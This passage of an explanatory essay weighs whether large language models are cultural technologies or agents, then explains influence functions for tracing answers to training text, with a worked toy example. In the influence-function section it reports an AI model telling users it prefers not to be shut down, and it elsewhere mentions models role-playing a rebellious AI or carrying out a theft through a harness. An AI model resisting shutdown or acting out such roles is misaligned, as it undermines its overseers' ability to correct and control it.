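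The five steps describe a pretrained model well, but they are less accurate for a model that has also learned from having its answers checked. Shalizi partly concedes this in a note to his 2025 essay, where he writes that developers can deliberately train a model to depart from the patterns in its source texts, and that he thinks the possibilities are huge. The more they do so, the less accurately "mechanised tradition" describes the model.

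Shalizi also proposes that intelligence is to intellect as labour is to capital. Karl Marx called machinery dead labour because it embodies work people did in the past. On this analogy, a user who believes she is dealing with an artificial mind is making the mistake Marx called fetishism. She sees a thing where there is really a relation between people, here between her and the people who wrote the training text.

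The comparison draws attention to the authors and to who owns the machine. It gives less support to the idea that mechanised intellect will remain only an aid to living intelligence, because capital often replaces labour. The power loom, which was also dead labour, put hand weavers out of work.

### Choosing which giant to stand on

When DeLong reposted Shalizi's slides, he added eight points. The most important is that the hard part of a problem is often deciding which earlier thinker or tradition to follow. Suppose a town asks why its new ring road hasn't shortened anyone's journey. A traffic engineer would examine the junctions, while an economist would say that a faster road attracts more drivers. Once the town has chosen the right approach, much of the remaining work is routine.

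DeLong thinks LLMs have an advantage here and compares them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to unintended cues from its questioner. A model similarly responds to cues in the prompt, millions of times a second, to find the part of the written record that best matches the conversation. On his account, the model's apparent reasoning is a series of jumps between old human conversations, each of which it briefly imitates.

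The comparison also exposes a weakness, because Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer. DeLong accepts that the user has to guide the model with cues. If the town's question mentions only junctions, the model may well answer as an engineer would. Supplying good cues takes knowledge of the subject, which the people who most need help choosing a giant don't have.

Barzun included in intellect the channels that bring the right piece of knowledge to a problem, but until recently people such as teachers and librarians did much of that work. If software could choose well for a problem nobody had met before, it would be doing something most people credit to intelligence, and stored intellect would be hard to distinguish from live intelligence. DeLong prefers to credit human culture. He argues that if smoothing over old text yields this much apparent understanding, the text must have been very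 repetitive, and much of what people regard as original thought must be repetition too.

### Information capital

If intellect resembles capital, the part of it that people have recorded can be called information capital. It consists of texts, code, data and other recorded knowledge, regarded as an asset that yields value when used. DeLong and Shalizi don't use the phrase in these works. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has a similar concept, semantic capital, which is meaningful information that increases someone's power to make sense of things. *Voluminous Yet Vacuous?* (Nannini, 2023) applies this concept to LLMs. Semantic capital is broader than information capital because it includes unrecorded skills and social norms.

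Treating knowledge as capital separates the size of the stock from what it yields. A report that nobody reads yields nothing, however good it is. An LLM that finds, translates and summarises the report raises its yield without adding to the stock. According to Floridi, people can lose semantic capital, leave it idle or misuse it, and its value can fall as truth erodes. Nannini expects LLMs to make the stock easier to use but fears they will also dilute it with text that only looks like information.

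Any number of people can use the same text at once, unlike a loom, so the text's owner earns money mainly by controlling access. Owning an AI model doesn't guarantee a profit either. In 2025, DeLong expected chipmakers to do well while most uses of AI lost money.

### Does a store think without living people?

DeLong is inconsistent about what the superintelligence consists of. In his October 2025 post it is all living humans thinking together, but in his comments on Shalizi it is five thousand years of written thought, to which LLMs are a front end. If everybody died tomorrow, the thinking would stop but the writing would survive for a while. Barzun held that intellect stands apart from the people who possess it, although only they could rebuild it if someone destroyed it. Legg and Hutter argued that a library isn't intelligent because it can't use what it contains. The written archive on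 its own is therefore information capital, and only the archive and its readers together have a good claim to be an intelligence.

Until recently those readers had to be human, but a story Shalizi retells makes this requirement look less permanent. In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, but their computer had not arrived. They gathered some graduate students, Simon's wife and his three children, aged nine to thirteen, and gave each of them an index card with, for example, a rule to carry out or a few axioms to remember. The group proved theorems by following the cards, and nobody had to understand the whole proof. Shalizi uses the story to argue that an AI program and a social organisation can be hard to tell apart. If he is right, a machine can do at least some of what a group achieves by dividing up mental work, without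 any people, though we need experiments to find out how much.

Shalizi is also more cautious than DeLong about how much the store of human knowledge can do. He wrote in April 2025 that markets, bureaucracies and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual mind could, but he wasn't sure that cultural traditions do. If large models could achieve such things, he had no idea what those things would be. His doubt is awkward for DeLong because Shalizi is an ally, and because in one version of DeLong's claim the superintelligence consists only of written tradition.

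### What the claim implies about machines

In his June 2025 outline, DeLong says that people don't need to build a superintelligence because they already have one. This claim is about need, so it leaves open whether a machine could outdo the one they have, and DeLong doesn't rule that out. He describes the possible sixth magic as prediction and control beyond the grasp of any individual, or even of all humans working together, and says "perhaps" to whether it has arrived. The economist Glen Weyl makes a similar claim about groups of people, which leaves the same question open.

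Shalizi is more dismissive, and writes that worrying about LLMs growing into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. He suspects that such fears come from old myths about artificial beings and the end of the world. That may explain why people find the idea gripping, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true. He also objects that a quantity can rise forever without becoming infinite. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, for example, grows with every term but never exceeds 1. This is a good reply to anyone who expects unlimited intelligence, but a machine would only have to pass the human level to be dangerous, and he gives no reason to think that progress will stop short of that.

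DeLong's explanation of human success is the part of his work that bears most directly on machines. Perhaps 400,000 humans of all kinds were alive 70,000 years ago, along with about 2 million other great apes, and DeLong doubts that any observer would have expected humans to become the dominant species. Humans and their domestic animals now make up 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. If humans owe this to pooling and storing knowledge and dividing up the work, then raw brainpower matters less than people who use the Agent framing often assume. A brilliant machine with no access to other people's knowledge, tools or labour would be in about the same position as Miller with her fishing line.

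But nobody is building a machine like that. An LLM starts out with much of the written record, and its copies can exchange notes far faster than people can gossip. DeLong credits these advantages with making humans dominant, and nothing in his argument implies that only humans can have them. His history is better evidence against a lone superintelligent machine than against the millions of cooperating copies that Amodei imagines. The best objection to those copies also comes from DeLong's account. Gossip is useful because different people know different things, but a million copies of one model start with the same knowledge and have the same blind spots. To match a human collective, they would have to specialise and learn from separate experience, as the people by the lake presumably did.

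## The 2025 Science article on AI as a cultural and social technology

DeLong uses history to explain why shared knowledge is so powerful. Whether an AI model is only a new way to access that knowledge depends on what the model does with it. Shalizi, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans take up this question in a March 2025 article in *Science*. They report no new experiment and argue that most people wrongly group large models with people and animals, when the models belong with writing, markets and bureaucracies.

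The argument starts from two kinds of technology, cultural and social. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, change how knowledge passes between people. Social technologies coordinate many people by processing information about them. In a market, for example, the price of tin reflects mining costs, strikes and rival uses. Most buyers never hear about these, but they can act sensibly on the price alone.

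According to Farrell and colleagues, a large model both summarizes human writing and transforms it. Like a library catalogue, it gives people a usable summary of more text than anyone could read. Unlike a catalogue, it can also recast a plain argument in flowery metaphors or reduce pages of ornate prose to a few clear lines. Its output, like a price, depends on what a great many people knew, although none of them wrote it. Developers with access to the training text can trace connections from an output to particular documents.

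Farrell and colleagues argue that AI models are not agents. Agents, such as people and other animals, perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies pass on the discoveries agents make this way, and would have nothing to pass on without them. Farrell and colleagues also argue that people mistake chatbots for agents because humans have always used characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to convey information, and chatbots continue that tradition.

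"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" accepts that an artificial system could in principle do all of this, since brains do, and that some robotics research is trying. It describes every such system in early 2025 as very far from human abilities. It denies that scaling, which means giving existing designs more data and computing power, will turn a large model into an agent. But developers have also added reinforcement learning, checkers and harnesses. If those count as new designs, agents could arrive soon without contradicting anything in the article.

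A commenter on Farrell's announcement of the article complained that the article offers resemblances instead of evidence, and never explains why a steam engine isn't a cultural technology too. A definition from Shalizi answers the second point. It says a cultural technology changes how people pass on knowledge, whereas knowing how to build an engine is only part of what they pass on. The distinction is still blurred, since steam engines also helped spread knowledge by pulling mail trains and powering newspaper presses.

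A more serious worry is that people will take the label to mean that AI is safe. Barandiaran and Almendros agree that LLMs are not autonomous agents, but they warn against supposing that the risks disappear once everyone recognizes the hype. Farrell and colleagues take several harms seriously, such as cultural sameness and concentrated ownership, but they regard the fear of superintelligent agents as a distraction. Their own comparison of AI to markets and bureaucracies gives a reason to doubt this. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell quotes Shalizi's description of markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems with an implacable drive to expand, although they have no purposes and aren't intelligent. If a market can do people serious harm without having goals, then showing that an AI system has no goals doesn't show that people can control it.

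### Rulers and teapots

The claim that models transmit but don't discover comes from Gopnik's earlier work. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes imitation, which spreads existing skills, from innovation, which produces new ones through contact with the world. Imitation allows some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can work out that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation goes further, to something that neither experience nor other people have supplied.

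Yiu and colleagues gave a series of problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. In one problem, the task is to draw a circle without a compass. The options are a ruler, which people associate with compasses but doesn't help; a teapot, whose round base can be traced; and a stove, which is irrelevant. In a companion question, the task is to pick the object that goes best with a compass, and the right answer is the ruler. Each model saw every problem six times, once for each order of the options, because the order affected its answers.

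| Percentage correct | Which object goes with the usual tool? (imitation) | Which object can replace it? (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

The weakest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 9 percent on innovation. Random choices would score 33 percent, so it wasn't guessing, but was pulled towards the ruler by its association with compasses. A system that had learned only which words tend to occur together would behave this way. But the gap between the two scores fell from 51 points in that model to 14 in gpt-3.5-turbo and 7 in GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly worse than the adults at innovation. It trailed the children by about 9 points, but this is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so it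 could be due to chance. Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4's better score came from the images in its training or from human feedback. All these models and their scores are now out of date.

Another set of experiments used a "blicket detector", an imaginary machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right block or combination of blocks on it. Both the machine and the word "blicket" are new, so the rule can't be recalled from memory. Four-year-olds tried out blocks until they worked out the rule. ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, failed to work it out from a description of the children's observations, though the children had the advantage of choosing their own experiments. Some models cited the researchers' published articles on blickets as the source of their answers, so the test was no longer new to them.

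Yiu and colleagues limited their conclusion to models that learn from text and images. They thought reinforcement learning was closer to what children do, because a system that acts can change its picture of the world when an action fails. But the reinforcement learners they tested on the blicket task also did badly.

### What a summary leaves out

Every social technology simplifies, and Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is largely about who loses as a result. Their best example comes from William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, buyers in a national grain market couldn't inspect every load, so the trade sorted grain into a few broad grades. The grades helped every honest dealer, but they also let the owners of grain elevators, the big storehouses that bought from farmers, profit from the range of quality within each grade.

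Suppose the better grade required 60 points out of 100. An elevator owner buys one load that scores 68 and another that scores 54, and pays the lower price for the second. An equal mix of the two scores 61, so he can sell all of it at the higher price. The grade is a lossy summary of quality, and he profits from the differences it omits. Farmers felt that someone was stealing from them but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical.

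LLMs also simplify. Shalizi explains that a model can respond sensibly to a prompt nobody has typed before only by treating it as similar to others and ignoring some of the differences. Which differences it ignores depends on what improves average results in training. Suppose 95 percent of cases are ordinary and 5 percent are rare. A change that raises accuracy on ordinary cases from 90 to 92 percent but lowers it on rare ones from 60 to 30 percent still raises the average from 88.5 to 88.9 percent, so training for the average will favour it. The model may not indicate that a case is unfamiliar, and people with rare cases may find their complaint as hard to put into words as the farmers did.

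### Orders without distortion

Farrell and Shalizi apply this mainly to government. They oppose the view that a bureaucracy is a chain of command in which each layer garbles the orders from above, and that AI agents would fix this by simply obeying. Dean Ball wrote in 2025 that chief executives would say "jump" and up to millions of agents would say "how high?" Soon afterward he joined the White House and became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier made a more academic case the same year. They imagine one vast system that does all of an agency's tasks, though they accept that citizens might lose some freedom as a result.

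Farrell and Shalizi say such ideas influenced DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the federal government. One of them asked someone close to the project whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026.

Their central objection is that officials make decisions as well as carrying them out. The Work Projects Administration, which created public jobs in the United States during the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving unemployed people immediate help. A computer program can find the best plan only after someone has decided how much of one goal to give up for the other. Disagreement about that tradeoff is political, and calculation can't settle it. Such choices come up at every level, so a leader can't make them all in advance.

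This is true, but it proves less than Farrell and Shalizi want. Officials have no formula either. They use judgement, and an LLM can produce a judgement on any case it receives. If an LLM did this work, whoever trains or instructs it would settle at once many questions that thousands of officials now settle separately. A ruler who wants obedience might welcome that. Farrell and Shalizi describe how an LLM might explain in detail what China's "dual circulation" economic strategy means for the manufacture of ball bearings, even if no senior official had ever written about it.

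They have better reasons to doubt that the orders would arrive undistorted. Chinese officials whose careers depended on growth figures learned to manipulate them, and officials who write the documents that an LLM reads could do much the same. A model that avoids embarrassing subjects may also hide bad news from the government that wanted it to avoid them. False reports to the government can be deadly. In Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took grain accordingly, and more than 30 million people starved. Unusual cases are another problem, because an official can rethink a rule that doesn't fit, while software tends to apply it anyway, sometimes with great confidence. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom they quote, finds that AI is good at sorting public comments into common themes but poor at spotting the one that reports a problem nobody knew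 about.

The essay sees uses for AI in government. LLMs could translate between the branches of the US armed forces, whose separate jargons cause so much confusion that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise terms. They could also connect the contents of a filing cabinet in Nebraska with statistics from Florida. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy equipped with LLMs will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect, since nobody can tell exactly what the models filter out. They admit that they haven't tested this against the rival view, and that a complicated description is almost bound to be more accurate than a simple one, which makes their prediction a safe one.

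Farrell gets closer to the real disagreement in a companion piece, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), where he asks whom officials should answer to. The same software could serve DOGE's supporters, who wanted officials to answer to the people at the top, or other reformers, who want to give officials more freedom to do what is obviously needed and to respond to the public.

### Four meanings of "cultural technology"

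People who agree that LLMs are a cultural technology can mean different things by it. Farrell compares four versions of the view in an August 2025 post, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* To see how they differ, suppose a student asks a chatbot for sources and it recommends a plausible book that doesn't exist.

In "Gopnikism", Shalizi's name for the view he shares with Gopnik, culture is a store of useful information about the world. The invented book is then an error in transmission, which the model can't correct because it can't check the world, although a search tool lets it do so up to a point. An interactionist would ask why the student believes the error. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who take this approach, think people are naturally good at detecting false claims made by others. But the invented title may sound more plausible than the truth, because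 it is the model's guess at the most likely answer, and the student can't detect an intent to deceive because there is none.

Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby, in his book *Language Machines*, hold that the most important properties of language depend neither on the world it describes nor on anyone's intentions. They consider the invented book as much a piece of culture as a real one, and care about how a machine that produces culture will change the institutions that rely on text. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds see the chatbot as role-playing, perhaps as a librarian who always has something to recommend, with no true self behind the role. With a suitable prompt, it can also play a rebellious AI from its training text.

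Farrell asks when each version is useful, and deliberately leaves aside which is right. The role-play version is the most useful here because, like Amodei's "personas", it explains how a store of human culture can come to behave like an agent. Shalizi, however, denies that an LLM has goals even in the sense that a thermostat does, and says that prompting one to "be an agent" merely yields the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He may be right about the text, but if a harness connects that text to a bank account, a role-played theft will still take the real money in it.

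### Can a library coin a name?

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, the philosopher Lederman and the linguist Mahowald (2024) look for behaviour that "bibliotechnism", their name for the view that LLMs are like libraries or photocopiers, can't explain. On this view, the words LLMs produce have meaning only at second hand, from people who meant something by them. For example, if a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make it.

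Lederman and Mahowald show that bibliotechnism can account for the new sentences LLMs write, which seem to be a problem for it. A program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name at random might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564." That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had thought of it before, but it has a meaning because its words and structure both come from human writing. If a program that picked every word at random produced the same sentence, it would mean no more than letters the wind had drawn in the sand. LLMs write intelligibly because their training text was intelligible, not by chance, and they would almost certainly produce gibberish if they had learned from it.

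New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give only true facts. It described "Marion Starlight", plainly Robespierre, who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the model can't have copied the reference from anyone. A purer case would be inventing names for the parts of a new picture made of keyboard characters, because the parts themselves would be new too. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this as well, but didn't test how reliably.

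A defender of the library can look for the missing intention in some human being, and there are four candidates:

- **The raters** who gave feedback in training. But models without such feedback also write meaningful text.
- **The developers**, who meant the model's words to have meaning, as the maker of a thermometer means its readings to be temperatures. But two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy produced meaningful text.
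- **The user** who wrote the prompt. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- **The reader** who interprets the answer. But a reader could interpret the marks in the sand equally well.

Lederman and Mahowald think the best defence of the library view is that the reader gives the name "Starlight" its reference, and they don't claim to have ruled this out. They suggest instead that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. They rely on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and intentions if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Like the predictive definition of an agent, this theory comes from Dennett. If we suppose the model has this intention, we can predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that LLMs have beliefs and intentions.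 They add that spiders may have them too, so having them doesn't make a system superintelligent.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues the opposite, that meaning and accountability lie only on the human side, because of what it takes to participate in a language game (Wittgenstein's term for the use of words within a shared activity). On this view, no advance in technology could change this. The argument may help decide who is responsible for what a chatbot writes, but it can't help predict the chatbot's output.

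The role-play view suggests a better objection. A person playing Twenty Questions chooses an object at the start, but according to Shanahan and his co-authors, an LLM keeps many objects in play and narrows them down with each answer. If GPT-4 did the same with Marion Starlight, then it had no particular person in mind when it wrote "born in the 18th century", and Robespierre was just the person the clues ended up fitting. Researchers could test this by restarting the model after each clue and counting how often it arrives at someone else. A model that first wrote the name in its private notes would pass easily. If the model kept changing its answer, it would still have coined a name, but it would be hard to argue that it had intended a particular person all along.

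### Hallucination and novelty since the article

Farrell and colleagues wrote that hallucination, the fluent invention of facts, is endemic in large models because they have no conception of truth and falsity. Their claim that hallucination is endemic has held up better than their explanation for it. Models still write false things even in favourable conditions. For example, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a model trained only on correct records of reasoning sometimes produced invalid ones, even when its final answer was right.

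The explanation fits a model that has only been pretrained. Yiu and colleagues add that a model's output probabilities don't distinguish ignorance from chance. A model might give even odds that a coin will land heads and that an obscure village had a railway station in 1890, although more data could settle only the second question. The explanation doesn't fit training in which a program checks the answers, so it holds mainly for questions that no program can check, which probably include most of what people ask chatbots.

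The same report fits poorly with the view of AI as a library. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a model's written reasoning. A model that reaches the right answer through dots or invalid steps can't have got there by repeating a human argument in writing.

The claim about novelty has held up less well. Farrell and colleagues expected large models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new. In 2025, Barandiaran and Almendros could still cite ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, two sets of unfamiliar puzzles, as tasks that are hard for models but that people can do without special expertise. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that leading models scored under 1 percent on the newer set. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent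 on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). AI systems also proved new mathematical theorems that year.

These results don't refute the denial about scaling, because developers have changed much more than scale. They fit rather well with the view of Yiu and colleagues that innovation comes from acting on the world and learning from the outcome. In a puzzle or a proof, a system can check whether it has succeeded. An agency that uses an LLM to read public comments has no such check on whether the model has missed the one comment that reports a previously unreported problem, so success at puzzles is weak evidence that the model will identify it.

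## Tracing a model's answers back to its training text

Farrell and colleagues argue that using a chatbot means dealing with the people who wrote its training text. If so, it should be possible to find out which of those people a given answer draws on. Researchers mainly try to do this by searching the training text for the same words as the answer, or by estimating how much each document changed the answer.

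Searching training text for a model's exact words is fast, and anyone can check the result. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output word for word. Small changes in wording break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name splits the match into short pieces that many files share. The tool would presumably miss a paraphrased argument for the same reason. A match also does not prove that a page affected the answer, since the model may have learned a common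 phrase from thousands of other pages.

### How influence functions work

Influence functions address the question of cause. They estimate how an answer would change if one document counted for slightly more in training. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model with an extra copy of the document, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every document. Statisticians worked out a shortcut in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adapted it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is

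influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the trained model's parameters and z for the document. L(z, θ) is the loss, which is high when the model predicts z badly. f is whatever we want to explain, usually the log-probability of the answer. ∇ denotes a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures of the average training loss, and it measures roughly how sharply that loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. The raised T means that two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

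The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The slopes of the loss give the push that an extra copy of z would exert on the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ (the inverse of H) gives the resulting change in the parameters, and multiplying that by the slopes of f gives the change in the answer.

Take a toy model with a single parameter, which does nothing but complete the phrase "Elephants don't play". Six of its ten training fragments end in "chess" and four in "football", so after training it gives "chess" a probability p of 0.6. Let θ be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope of the log-probability of "chess" is then 1 − p = 0.4, the slope of the loss on a "chess" fragment is −0.4, and H is p(1 − p) = 0.24. The influence of a "chess" fragment is

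−0.4 × (1/0.24) × (−0.4) = 0.67

One extra copy in a set of ten has a weight of 1/10, so the log-probability should rise by 0.067, raising the probability from 0.600 to 0.641. Retraining on all eleven fragments gives a probability of 7/11, or 0.636, which is close to the estimate.

It is much less accurate for large changes. If we remove all six "chess" fragments, adding up their six small effects predicts a fall from 0.60 to 0.40, but a model trained without "chess" would give it a probability of 0. When many documents contain the same thing, each one gets little credit, even though together they are indispensable.

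For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues therefore use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the network's layers as independent and approximates each layer's part of H with two much smaller tables, one for the signals that enter the layer and one for the error signals that come back during training. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries, while the two small tables have about a million each. A final step corrects the estimated curvature in each main direction.

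Calculating the slopes of the loss for every training document also takes about as much computation as training the model again. Grosse and colleagues therefore scored a sample of the text and handled many questions in one pass.

A deeper problem than these shortcuts is that the formula assumes training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, whereas developers of large models stop long before that. The method actually approximates the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model that keeps its other behaviour nearly fixed, and full retraining could have different effects.

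### From shared words to shared themes

A score of 1 on the scale used by Grosse and colleagues means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for the eight questions whose scores they plotted. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence. That 1 percent is still tens of thousands of passages, so Farrell and colleagues may have understated the number of sources when they wrote of thousands of earlier applicants behind a cover letter.

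The passages that most influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. One question was how many clips Natalia sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, an influential passage came from a lawsuit about the clips that hold up an elevator. For the largest, one of the top passages worked step by step through a puzzle about average numbers of friends. English passages that influenced an English answer had almost no effect on its Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but this effect grew with model size.

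In the best-known example, a user tells an AI assistant that it's about to be shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to keep existing. The top training passages for the smallest model, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, share a few words with this reply. For the largest model, the top passage is a scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, talks to the crew who are about to leave it, and the second is about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

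Shalizi identifies the Hal scene as part of Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* and uses it to illustrate his claim that generative AI is information retrieval. "Retrieval" is a loose description of this example, and an even looser one of the man in the desert. The reply doesn't repeat a sentence from either story. Both stories have a character whose existence may be about to end, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating such characters at a high level of abstraction. They think this imitation explains its behaviour better than sophisticated planning does. Their explanation also gives some support to Amodei's worry that fiction could shape how an AI behaves.

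Models sometimes memorise text. When Grosse and colleagues had the models complete six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, the most influential documents contained those passages almost word for word. This suggests that the method can detect copying. In the assistant's ordinary answers, they found no clear case of a copied sentence or a paragraph that followed a source's train of thought, though they couldn't rule out subtler copying. The models they studied dated from 2023 and were smaller than the assistant whose answers they were used to explain.

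The opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* was among the six. The top document for it was a reader's review of a different novel, *The Dinner*, that begins by quoting the line. The review scored only 0.009. The elephant example would lead us to expect a low score, since one more copy of a very common sentence changes little. Influence functions find documents, and the writer of a document may not have originated its ideas. Here the trace led to a reviewer, though most readers would want to credit Tolstoy.

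Another result counts against comparing these models to well-organised libraries. Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much various training sentences would help a model to complete it. Sentences that put the office before the name helped a lot. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" helped much less, and it helped just as much with the office deleted, so the benefit came from the name alone. Someone who found that sentence in a library could use it to work out either who held the office or which office Pfaff held. Full training might overcome this limitation, but the estimates wouldn't show whether it does.

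### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same approximation to compare answers that need a fact with answers that need reasoning. The researchers studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents from the models' training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 easy mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or a linear equation.

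The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. The larger model was given more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared in those documents twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

Documents that explain how to get the answer did turn up. The formula for the slope of a line, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), appeared as a line of JavaScript in one document and as a multiple-choice exercise in another. Documents with the method were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common among the influential documents as in the training text. The people whose writing contributed to a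 correct slope answer therefore include programmers who never saw the two points in the question.

The 5 million documents are only a small sample, so if the models were copying answers from rare pages, the sample would probably not include those pages. Ruis and colleagues point out that the sample did contain steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 sums, in documents that didn't reach the top 500. However, they found a complete answer for only one of the 20, so their search had little chance of detecting a model that copied whole solutions.

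The pattern of scores gives Ruis and colleagues a better argument. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to the others in the same way. This is natural if the document teaches a method, but hard to explain if the model looks up each answer separately. The overlap was mostly absent for factual questions, and also for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, so similar appearance can't be the main cause. These results cover only very simple mathematics, and they accept that models may still retrieve answers that occur often enough in training.

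### Checking the estimates by removing text

These findings depend on the accuracy of the estimates, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested directly in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed every sentence they could find with a particular feature, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself") or the names of both Warsaw and Poland, and trained again. If a model could do something only when it had seen those sentences, a good influence function should rank them highest.

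The results were mixed. For sentences of the type "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right feature. For reflexives the figure was 30 percent at best, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". For facts the figure was at most 35 percent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects.

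The method explains only part of this. The Wikipedia model got about 660 of 3,221 facts right. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both things in a fact, and many that named only one, the retrained model missed just 261 of those 660. The filter may have overlooked some sentences, and removing a name can make a multiple-choice question easier by eliminating a tempting wrong answer. Even so, a model can apparently get a fact right without having read a sentence that states it, which makes the distinction between facts that a model retrieves and methods that it generalises less clear.

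More computing power has not solved the problem. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) traced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters back through all 160 billion tokens of its training text, but keyword search still did better at finding documents that state a given fact. Those documents aren't necessarily the ones the model learned the fact from. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies find that influence estimates correspond only weakly to the actual effects of giving documents more weight or filtering them out.

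In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a trained model towards and away from one of its own outputs, then see which training documents it predicts better or worse. Their method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call tracing outputs to training data a fundamental open problem.

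Disagreement between methods also makes abuse possible. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about their data. For now, influence scores can indicate what sort of text an ability comes from, but they would be a poor basis for deciding how much to pay a particular author.

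### Planets without gravity

A model could also depend on its training text by learning to continue the patterns in it without learning the rule that produced them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets because he had noticed that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law can also be used to answer questions that have nothing to do with ellipses.

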